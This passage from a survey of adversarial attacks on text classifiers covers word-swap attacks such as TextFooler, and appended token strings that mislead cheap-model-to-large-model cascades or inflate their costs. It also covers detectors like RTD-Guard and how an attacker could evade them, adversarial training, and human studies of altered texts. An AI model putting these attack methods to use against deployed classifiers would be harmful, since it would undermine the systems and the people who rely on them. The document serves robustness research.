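No model was the most robust to every attack. Added vowel marks barely affected MARBERT, perhaps because its training data included a wide range of dialects and messy tweets. But it lost 39 points to synonyms, while AraBERT lost 13. AraBERT also generated the synonyms in this attack, which may be why they rarely fooled it. The sixth attack respelled words to imitate other dialects and did the most damage to CaMeLBERT, whose accuracy fell to 64%.

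Arabic writers usually leave out the short vowel marks, and the original dataset had none. Deleting all such marks before classification would therefore restore every tweet in the first attack exactly. The 2% for AraBERT was measured without this filter. The marks can also change a word's meaning, so some of the altered tweets may no longer mean the same thing as the originals.

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 76 points on average, more than any other attack, but it also changed the text most. The average similarity between a tweet and its paraphrase was 61% on the angular scale, or an angle of about 69 degrees. TextAttack's version of TextFooler allows at most 29 degrees. The paraphrases came from a model built to summarize text, and a summary can drop the words that express an opinion. Some of the labels counted as errors may well be correct for paraphrases that have lost the tweet's original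 sentiment.

### Large language models and chains of models

Large language models can also classify text when someone gives them the categories and asks for a label. Because they are expensive to run, some systems put them last in a chain of models. A small, cheap model answers first, and a decision module, usually another small language model, either accepts the answer or passes the text to a larger model.

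Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked such chains by appending a string of tokens to the text, leaving the original words unchanged. One part of the string is meant to make the small model give a wrong answer, and the other is meant to control the decision module. They chose the tokens with a gradient method similar to HotFlip, then tried the same strings on other chains without adjusting them.

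The table shows three of their two-model chains. The chains' accuracies come in steps of half a percentage point, which would fit a test set of 200 texts.

| Chain | Whole chain | Small model alone | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, string made for this chain | 78.0% → 21.0% | 48.0% → 16.0% | 76.0% → 63.0% |
| Open models, string made for another chain | 84.5% → 45.5% | 54.5% → 34.5% | 85.0% → 51.0% |
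| Commercial models, string made for another chain | 94.0% → 74.5% | 81.5% → 71.0% | 94.0% → 88.0% |

In all three cases the chain did worse under attack than its large model would have done alone. Sun and colleagues derive the reason. For two models, the chain's error rate minus the large model's error rate equals

P(stop) × (E_small − E_large),

where P(stop) is the share of texts that never reach the large model, and the two E terms are the models' error rates on those texts. In the first row, the chain is wrong on 79% of texts and the large model on 37%, a difference of 42 points. The expression in brackets can't exceed 1, so at least 42% of the texts must have stopped at the small model. The attack worked largely by keeping difficult texts away from the model that could have handled them.

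An attacker can also do the opposite and send texts to the large model to increase the bill. In one setting, the attack raised the token cost by 148.9%. A success rate that counts only wrong labels does not measure this added cost.

These results don't show that larger models are more robust. The large model lost fewer points than the small one in the first and third rows, but in the second row it lost 34 points and the small model lost 20. The comparison also isn't a fair test of size, because Sun and colleagues optimized the strings against the small model and the decision module, not against the large model.

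The low success rate of word swaps against the fact-checking systems that Bethany and colleagues tested is also hard to interpret, because the swaps came from attacks on substitute models. It could mean that large models resist word swaps, or that swaps chosen for one model rarely work on another, as Jin and colleagues found for film reviews. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher would have to attack small and large versions of the same model separately, with the same constraints and query budget.

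Unlike word swaps, the appended strings also do some of their damage simply by adding meaningless text to the end of the input. Even a random, unoptimized string noticeably lowered the chains' accuracy. A human reader would easily notice this text but ignore it.

### Detecting altered texts

A defender can try to detect and reject altered texts instead of making the classifier more robust. Perplexity is an obvious signal, but it catches some attacks better than others. In *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a perplexity detector caught 69.5% of TextFooler's altered news stories but only 23.0% of BAE's, which contain words with a high probability under a language model. Both figures were measured with the detector allowed to flag 10% of unaltered texts by mistake.

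Their own detector, RTD-Guard, uses a language model called ELECTRA, which learned during training to spot words that another model had swapped into a sentence. This is close to what a word-swap attack does, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. It works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word or piece of a word, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. The detector hides the five most suspicious ones.
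3. It queries the classifier twice, once with the text as received and once with those words hidden.
4. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its first answer has changed by more than about 0.3.

The method relies on the label change being easy to reverse. An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text just past the classifier's decision boundary, so removing a few of the swapped words restores the original label. In one example, a classifier labelled an altered sports story as science and technology with 63% confidence. With the suspicious words hidden, it labelled the story as sport with 98% confidence. An unaltered text usually keeps its label when a few odd words are removed, because those tend to be names and rare terms that matter little to the prediction.

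Zhu and colleagues tested the RTD-Guard detector on BERT with three datasets and four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a version of TextFooler with stricter constraints. It caught between 96.3% and 100% of the altered texts at a 10% false alarm rate. The stricter constraints did little to help altered texts avoid detection. On news stories, RTD-Guard caught every text from the stricter attack and 97.5% of those from ordinary TextFooler.

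A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 98% of attacks will flag about 100 legitimate texts for each attack it catches. Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried to filter out their appended strings. At its strongest setting, a perplexity filter stopped about 62% of the attacks but interfered with 25% of ordinary inputs. A filter based on the number of characters per token stopped about 79% and interfered with 46%.

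If an attack has to change the label and also escape detection, its success rate becomes

s × (1 − r),

where s is the ordinary success rate and r is the share of successful texts that the detector catches. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of long film reviews in 2019, and RTD-Guard catches 98.5% of its altered reviews on that dataset. If both figures held for the same classifier, the combined success rate would be only 1.3%.

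That calculation assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The test texts came from an existing collection, and the attacks that produced them weren't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could add it to the search as another constraint and reject any candidate it flags. The attack could also continue after the label changes, until the classifier still gives the wrong label when five words are hidden. This would take more queries and probably more changed words, and it would fail on some texts. The 1.3% is therefore a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve against the classifier and detector together.

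## Experiments that change one part of an attack at a time

In 2019, Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler fooled an LSTM on 99.7% of long film reviews, compared with 97.0% for the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, the rates were 95.8% and 70.0%. These rates don't show whether TextFooler has the better search, because the two attacks also use different filters. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a word-vector similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack requires 0.75, and the two attacks filter whole sentences differently. A looser filter leaves more substitutes to try, which can raise the success rate even if the search is no better.

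The same problem affects much of the literature. Yoo and colleagues mention a 2019 attack whose developers claimed that it searched better than the genetic algorithm, although it had no constraint to preserve meaning. The lead that Singh and colleagues reported for GAversary over BAE in June 2026 is equally hard to interpret. Papers sometimes also use different measures. *S-GBT* (2026), which presents a defence, gives accuracy under attack only for texts that the model first classified correctly, which makes its figures higher than usual.

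The remedy is to change one part of the attack and keep the others fixed, which TextAttack's design makes easy.

### Four kinds of constraint

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
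|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | No new grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unaltered | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

An attacker may not need to meet all four constraints. Someone trying to get a plagiarized paper past a checker needs correct grammar, but someone distributing an illegal PDF can ignore whether the text looks suspicious, like the person streaming a pirated boxing match in Gilmer and colleagues' example.

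TextFooler and the genetic attack aim to preserve meaning and grammar and to avoid suspicion. To test whether they do, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset. Ten crowd workers per example rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

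The workers were not asked whether the two texts were "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer. The gap between the two attacks is also hard to interpret, because TextFooler was run against BERT and the genetic attack against an LSTM.

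The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which occurred 20 times in the original texts and 294 times in the altered ones.

In the test of suspicion, judges saw a mixture of original short film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, and guessed which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered reviews for originals.

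### TextFooler with stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then built an adjusted version of TextFooler, with the same search but stricter constraints, and used human ratings to set the thresholds:

1. Workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From these ratings, Morris and colleagues chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9.
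2. With that fixed, they generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 examples from each. At 0.98, the workers on average agreed that the meaning survived.
3. They added LanguageTool to reject any version with new grammatical errors.

The adjusted attack also uses a different encoder, a BERT model trained to judge similarity, so its 0.98 threshold is not on the same scale as TextFooler's sentence threshold.

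In one review, ordinary TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", and the adjusted version changed it to "some clever traits". Both changes fooled BERT. Of ten randomly chosen reviews, the adjusted version succeeded only on this one, while ordinary TextFooler succeeded on nine.

The table shows the results against BERT. Workers did not rate the sentence pairs in the last two rows.

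| Dataset | Meaning rating, ordinary → adjusted | Success rate, ordinary → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (more varied sentence pairs) | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The Yelp examples were still slightly below 4. Judges became worse at spotting altered short reviews but still guessed correctly 58.8% of the time, so these reviews were not quite indistinguishable from real ones.

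For the three review datasets, the rates for ordinary TextFooler exactly match those calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so they probably come from a different BERT model. The difference hardly affects the conclusion. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search and constraints themselves on short film reviews, the success rate was 91.1%, so the fall to 10.6% is even larger.

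To find out which constraint mattered most, they removed one at a time from the adjusted attack.

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

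The word-similarity threshold had by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of long film reviews, slightly more than ordinary TextFooler did. The strict sentence threshold and the grammar checker together therefore made those reviews no harder to attack, possibly because a single swap changes little in a text of more than 200 words.

Removing constraints one at a time understates their combined effect, because a swap that fails two of them is still rejected when either one is removed. On short film reviews, the three removals add 1.0, 18.1 and 42.3 points, or 61.4 in total, but the gap between the ordinary and adjusted attacks is at least 76 points. Removing the grammar checker may have little effect because the other constraints already reject most ungrammatical swaps, so the small effect doesn't show that the checker catches few errors.

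### The same constraints with two searches

To compare two search methods under the same constraints, Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search on 1,000 short film reviews, each once with TextFooler's constraints and once with the adjusted ones.

| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77 queries) | 95.0% (3,226 queries) |
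| Adjusted | 10.6% (27 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

Under equal constraints, the genetic search succeeds more often than TextFooler's greedy search, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues' comparison implied. TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser constraints. But the genetic search needs about 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under the loose constraints and over 160 times as many under the strict ones, so the greedy search is still the better choice for most purposes.

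Changing the search method moved the success rate by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while changing the constraints moved it by more than 80 points. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance, since each rate has a margin of error of about 2 points.

### Many searches in fixed spaces

Yoo and colleagues extended this approach to more search methods. They defined a search space as all the altered texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow, and ran every method in three such spaces:

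- **Embedding:** neighbours in a counter-fitted word embedding, with minimums of 0.9 for both word similarity and BERTScore.
- **HowNet:** words with matching sememes, with a minimum BERTScore of 0.9.
- **WordNet:** dictionary synonyms, with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.9.

All three require the new word to be the same part of speech as the original, forbid changes to stopwords and allow each word to be changed only once. Yoo and colleagues also had to alter the genetic and particle swarm searches, because the original versions could combine two texts that met the constraints into one that broke them.

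The table shows success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
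| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The worst search method in the HowNet space beats the best one in the embedding space by 25 points. This doesn't show that HowNet gives better synonyms, because the HowNet space has no limit on word similarity. Only comparisons within a column change just one part of the attack.

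For a given victim model, dataset and search space, search methods that use more queries usually succeed more often, but the gains shrink quickly. Across all 15 combinations, particle swarm was on average only 1.2% more successful than beam search and typically needed over six times as many queries. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 combinations and had a higher success rate in just one. PWWS, which ranks words by both their importance and their best substitute, was on average 2.5% less successful than plain greedy search and needed more queries in 8 of the 15.

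On both kinds of review, search methods that rank the words before swapping any do well with a small query budget, but plain greedy and beam search overtake them as the budget grows. With the smallest budgets, a random order beats ranking by deletion, which uses one query per word before it tries any swap. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search and particle swarm.

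The value of importance ranking also depends on the rest of the attack. In Jin and colleagues' test, BERT stayed far more accurate when the attack picked words at random than when it ranked them. But the attack could change only a fixed share of the words, so each poor choice used up part of that limit. Yoo and colleagues let the random version continue through the whole text. With replacements drawn from the embedding space, it succeeded on 17.6% of short film reviews, compared with 17.0% for ranking by deletion.

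### When there is little to search

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Don't Search for a Search Method* why the methods get such similar results in the embedding space. The embedding contains 65,713 words, but at a minimum similarity of 0.9, a word has only 0.72 neighbours on average. The other constraints remove some of those, so there are usually almost no substitutes to choose from.

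One test used a method that picks an allowed substitute at random, without comparing the options. On short film reviews, it succeeded 11.5% of the time with about five queries, while particle swarm optimization succeeded 22.0% of the time with about 2,500. A version that kept sampling reached 17.3% with 15 queries, but unlike the other methods, it could change the same word more than once.

Without constraints, success rates are too high to distinguish the methods. Every established method succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, and repeated random sampling reached 98.7% with 16 queries. However, random sampling changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for plain greedy search.

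Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's victim models are too easy to break and its constraints too strict for useful research on search methods. The methods differ much more in an intermediate space, such as Yoo and colleagues' HowNet space, where ranking by deletion succeeded on 53.6% of short film reviews and particle swarm on 82.4%. That gap of 29 points falls to 5 in the embedding space, so we can't tell from one experiment how much better one search method is than another in general.

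### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their original labels to a model's training data. Several experiments have tested whether this makes the model harder to fool, with conflicting results.

| Experiment | Model and data | Altered texts in training | Result under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | BERT, short film reviews | Added once | Accuracy 11.5% → 18.7% |
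| Morris and colleagues, *Reevaluating* | BERT, short film reviews | Added once | No significant change |
| Morris and colleagues, *TextAttack* | LSTM, 3,000 film-review sentences | Replace the originals, regenerated periodically | Accuracy 2.2% → 29.6% |

The first two experiments are nearly the same, so their disagreement is the most puzzling. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each dataset and found that robustness varied considerably with the random starting point and the number of passes through the data. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model of each kind and happened to get a more robust one. Jin and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and don't say how many models they trained. Their gain of 7 points is larger than sampling error on 1,000 reviews would usually produce, but sampling error doesn't include the variation between training runs.

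Morris and colleagues also compared two sets of training examples. Ordinary TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts from 9,595 training reviews, and the adjusted version produced 825. Training on the first set lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews, while training on the second raised it slightly. The difference could be because the stricter version's examples were better or because there were far fewer of them.

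The large gain in the TextAttack paper came with a large loss of clean accuracy. The attack's success rate against the LSTM fell from 97% to 52%, but the LSTM's clean accuracy also fell, from 77.3% to 61.9%. Under HotFlip, the success rate fell from 16% to 10%, which suggests a more robust model, but accuracy under attack fell from 64.6% to 55.8% because the model made more errors before any attack. The experiment also changed several things at once. The ordinary model stopped training early, while the other trained for 20 passes on data in which altered texts had replaced the originals.

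Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made regenerating altered texts during training fast enough to use with BERT. Their attack, A2T, ranks words with a gradient and checks meaning with a smaller sentence encoder. On 1,000 long film reviews, switching TextFooler to gradient ranking alone cut the attack time from 17,268 seconds to 8,760, and A2T took 5,988. In training, they kept the original texts and, before each pass, added new altered versions equal to 20% of the data.

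The table gives success rates against BERT before and after this training, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Attacked by A2T | Attacked by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| MR | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

The model became much more resistant to the attack it had trained on. Its resistance to TextFooler, which has looser constraints, improved greatly only on long film reviews. Clean accuracy rose slightly on all three review datasets, unlike in the LSTM experiment.

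Yoo and Qi also tested the adversarially trained model on TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary model, and it classified 94% of the long film reviews correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jin and colleagues found that even models with no adversarial training correctly classify most long reviews altered to fool a different model. A new attack on the adversarially trained model still succeeded 66% of the time.

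### Why the training experiments disagree

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tested how much regeneration matters by training BERT in several ways with the same set of allowed swaps. They attacked each model with TextFooler and their own search, allowing each attack up to 2,000 queries, and counted a text as broken if either succeeded. They averaged the results over three runs.

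| Training | Accuracy under attack, IMDB | Accuracy under attack, SST-2 (short film reviews) | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 80.5% | 1× |
| TextFooler's texts, added once | 49.0% | 83.5% | 56× |
| 12 random versions of each text, added once | 60.1% | 84.2% | 12× |
| TextFooler's texts, regenerated throughout | 67.4% | 84.0% | 58× |
| Their own search, regenerated throughout | 78.9% | 85.3% | 271× |

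On long reviews, regenerating TextFooler's texts more than tripled the gain for almost the same training time. Texts generated only once exploit the weaknesses of the original model, which retraining changes. They did no better than random ones, as a single random version of each review gave 50.3%, compared with 49.0% for TextFooler's.

On short reviews, every method gained between 3 and 5 points. The filters allow an average of about 28 versions of a short review and more than 10^64 of a long one, so the model has much less to learn on short reviews. This probably explains part of the disagreement, because Jin and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both used short reviews and added the texts only once. In that setup, the benefit should be small and easily lost in the variation between runs.

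That can't be the whole explanation, because adding texts once sometimes helps a lot. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences under the same limits on similarity, substitutes, changed words and queries. Adding altered texts to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 19.0% on long film reviews and from 19.1% to 38.6% on news stories. FreeLB++, which shifts the word embeddings during training and needs no substitute words, raised accuracy further, to 45.3% and 51.5%.

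The same experiments show how easily a test can overstate how well a defence works. Three of the methods train with a list of synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave them the attacker's own list, their accuracy under TextFooler on news stories rose by 11 to 16 points. Ivgi and Berant's models were also trained and attacked with the same synonyms, so their gains might be smaller against an attacker with a different list. All these experiments predate Raina and colleagues' warning about extreme confidence, and some of the gains may come from probabilities that mislead the attacker's search.

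### Whether the thresholds are right

A controlled experiment can measure the effect of raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, but it can't establish that 0.9 is the right value. Morris and colleagues based their threshold on human ratings, which is better than guessing, but they still had to decide that an average of 4 was good enough. Examples can average 4 even if readers reject many of them. Word pairs rated out of context may also behave differently in a sentence. Morris and colleagues say that their constraints won't suit every attack.

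Evidence suggests that the thresholds are too weak. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found that high word or sentence similarity doesn't reliably exclude swaps that change the meaning, and that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. LanguageTool detected no grammatical errors introduced by the adjusted TextFooler, but that was guaranteed because the attack had already used LanguageTool to reject swaps that introduced them.

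The candidate replacements are poor. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, Chiang and Lee found an average of only 0.22 synonyms that fitted the word's sense in the sentence, and another 1.01 that fitted a different sense. PWWS also often picks a synonym for the wrong sense. Of the 26,600 words it swapped in news stories, 20.2% were replaced with a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% with one for the wrong sense. These counts probably understate the number of suitable synonyms, since they rely on software to identify each word's sense and treat WordNet as a complete list of synonyms, but even a generous correction would leave many bad swaps.

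Other evidence suggests that the thresholds are too strict for some purposes. Ivgi and Berant used different filters, including a limit on how much a swap may raise perplexity, and allowed changes to 10% of the words. In a small check, readers labelled 96% of the altered long film reviews correctly, compared with 98% of the originals. The attacks succeeded on about 56% of the long reviews that ordinary BERT first classified correctly, about four times the 13.9% for the adjusted TextFooler. Their search was also stronger, so the filters don't account for the whole difference. The readers' labels also don't show whether the swaps preserved meaning, which Morris and colleagues asked their readers to judge, because a swap can alter what a review says about a film without changing whether the reviewer liked it.

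## What human readers make of the altered sentences

A similarity filter only estimates whether an altered text still reads like the original. Checking that estimate requires human readers, and people who design attacks have rarely used many. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reviewed the papers on 15 attacks. Three tested their attacks without human readers, and most of the others used 20 or fewer.

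Researchers have put four different questions to readers: whether the label is the same, whether the meaning is the same, whether the text is grammatical, and whether it looks altered. One sentence can get different answers to each. Take "The acting is superb", from a film review:

| Altered version | Same label? | Same meaning? | Grammatical? | Looks altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighting is superb | Yes | No | Yes | No |
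| The acting are superb | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| The acting is dreadful | No | No | Yes | No |
| The behaving is superb | Yes | Unclear | Barely | Yes |

An altered sentence is valid if readers give it the same label as the original. Some papers instead use "validity" to mean that the sentence keeps its original meaning, so their figures aren't comparable with those based on labels.

### Whether the label survives

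For the TextFooler paper, Jin and colleagues altered 100 short film reviews to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI sentence pairs to fool BERT. For each task, two native English speakers labelled a shuffled mix of the original and altered texts. They gave both versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs.

Word swaps more easily change the correct label of a sentence pair, because whether one sentence follows from the other depends on details. In Jin and colleagues' example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat running. If the attack changes it to "a girl is running", it no longer follows, since the kid may be a boy. The same swap in a film review probably wouldn't change whether the review is positive or negative.

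Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 378 adults. They recruited 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and 200 through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Nine attacks from TextAttack altered IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews so that they fooled classifiers, and no text was longer than 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time, without being told how the attacks chose replacements. Later they saw altered texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved.

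| Attack | Readers gave the dataset's label | Readers called it computer-altered | Clarity (1–4) | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
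| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 | – |

FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA is another genetic attack. Readers made about 210 label judgments for each attack, so the margins of error in the first column are roughly 5 to 7 points. The results for the top four attacks don't differ significantly from those for the original sentences.

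The paper concludes that readers would put 28.14% of altered texts in a different class. This figure overstates the attacks' effect, because readers also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.22% of the original texts.

With two labels, the 55.4% for BAE and CLARE is barely better than guessing. Both attacks take their replacements from a masked language model, which readily produces antonyms. The other columns fit that explanation. Texts from these two attacks were clearer and aroused less suspicion than average, but scored lowest for keeping the meaning. Readers seem to have understood the texts well but found a different meaning from the original, and where that happened, the classifier's new label was right.

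Changing more words did not make readers more likely to pick the wrong label. One reversed adjective is enough.

### Whether the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues also asked readers to rate each altered text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs, which suggests that TextFooler usually preserves meaning.

Later studies got much worse results, perhaps partly because they asked the question differently. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave TextFooler 2.47 on a scale where 2 meant the text "somehow" kept its meaning and 3 meant it almost did. Morris and colleagues' crowd workers were similarly lukewarm. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed workers only the passage around a swap, with the changed word highlighted,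 rather than asking whether two long texts were similar.

Researchers collected word swaps that four attacks had made in news stories and Yelp reviews to fool BERT. For each attack, workers saw 100 swaps in context and rated whether each preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). A swap counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

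| Attack | Average rating in context | Acceptable swaps | Estimated share of texts with only acceptable swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is the source of the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. No worker judged a whole text. Hauser and colleagues calculated the figure as

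P(every swap acceptable) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful texts with i swaps and q is the share of acceptable swaps. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so the estimate is 24% for a text with one swap, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three.

The formula treats swaps in the same text as independent, but Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. If good swaps cluster in certain texts, the true share is higher than the formula's estimate. In the extreme case, 24% of texts have only good swaps and the rest have none, so the share is 24% however many words the attack changes.

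Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too generous, for two reasons. Readers are probably harsher on a sentence with several changes than on each change alone. Also, three of the four attacks choose the final swap for its similarity to the original, so earlier swaps in a text should be worse than average. The second reason applies only to texts with several swaps. When a text has one swap, that swap is the final one and should be better than average, and these texts contribute most to the estimate. Sampling error also makes the estimate uncertain. With 100 swaps, q for TextFooler could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%, which puts the figure for two swaps between about 2.5% and 10%.

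Having people judge whole texts is better. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, report success rates before and after human judges rejected texts whose meaning had changed. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of texts the judges accepted, which was 18% for TextFooler, 33% for PWWS and 12% for BAE. These shares are several times Hauser and colleagues' estimates. The comparison is loose because the judges may have been more lenient and the versions of BAE clearly differ. BAE fooled BERT on 96.8% of news stories in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 14.27% in Hauser and colleagues'. Still, Hauser and colleagues' estimate that 96% to 99% of the altered texts lose meaning is probably too high, though the finding that most of them lose some meaning looks solid.

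Many of the bad swaps are probably synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. Chiang and Lee counted these without asking readers. For example, to replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "urge" as well as "commend".

Tests by Chiang and Lee also show why the filters let such swaps through. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the sentence encoder's similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. With random common words, the score stayed above roughly 0.80 even after ten replacements. Other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tend to score higher on word similarity than true synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours swaps that keep the meaning but break the grammar. LanguageTool misses most of these errors, reporting an average of 0.97 in sentences that averaged 4.37 wrong verb forms.

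### Why a review can pass one test and fail the other

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies disappears when labels and meaning are considered separately. Jin and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues broadly agree that TextFooler does little to change the labels people give film reviews. The studies still disagree about meaning, since Jin and colleagues' judges saw little damage to it and the later studies found a lot.

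An altered text can keep its label and still lose some of its meaning. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reprints a review from Morris and colleagues' study. In the original, the director "has created a beautiful canvas" and the lead actor "proves once again" that he is the best in the business. TextFooler changed these phrases to "has fabricated a sumptuous canvas" and "testifies once again". The review is still full of praise, so its label still fits. But "fabricated" and "testifies" differ in meaning from the words they replaced, and a worker rating those swaps alone would have good reason to reject them.

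Readers only have to decide whether a review is positive or negative, and the review usually contains several clues, so they can often still label it correctly after an attack garbles one clause. This is less likely with short texts, and even less likely in tasks such as fact-checking, where changing one name or number can change the correct answer.

### Grammar and suspicion

Jin and colleagues had judges rate grammar from 1 to 5. TextFooler's changes lowered the scores by only about 0.2 points, from 4.22 to 4.01 on reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 on sentence pairs.

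Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers saw grammatical errors in 38.9% of altered texts, that they saw fewer errors when the attack had changed more words, and that bad grammar didn't make a text more suspicious. These odd results would make sense if someone had reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" means no errors. If the answers were reversed, readers called 44.6% of the grammatical texts computer-altered and 73.0% of the ungrammatical ones. A reversal would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when readers see its texts alone (53.8%) and the fewest added errors when they see the originals too (16.4%). In answer to the side-by-side question, which doesn't have this ambiguity, readers found new errors in 40.6% of altered texts. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

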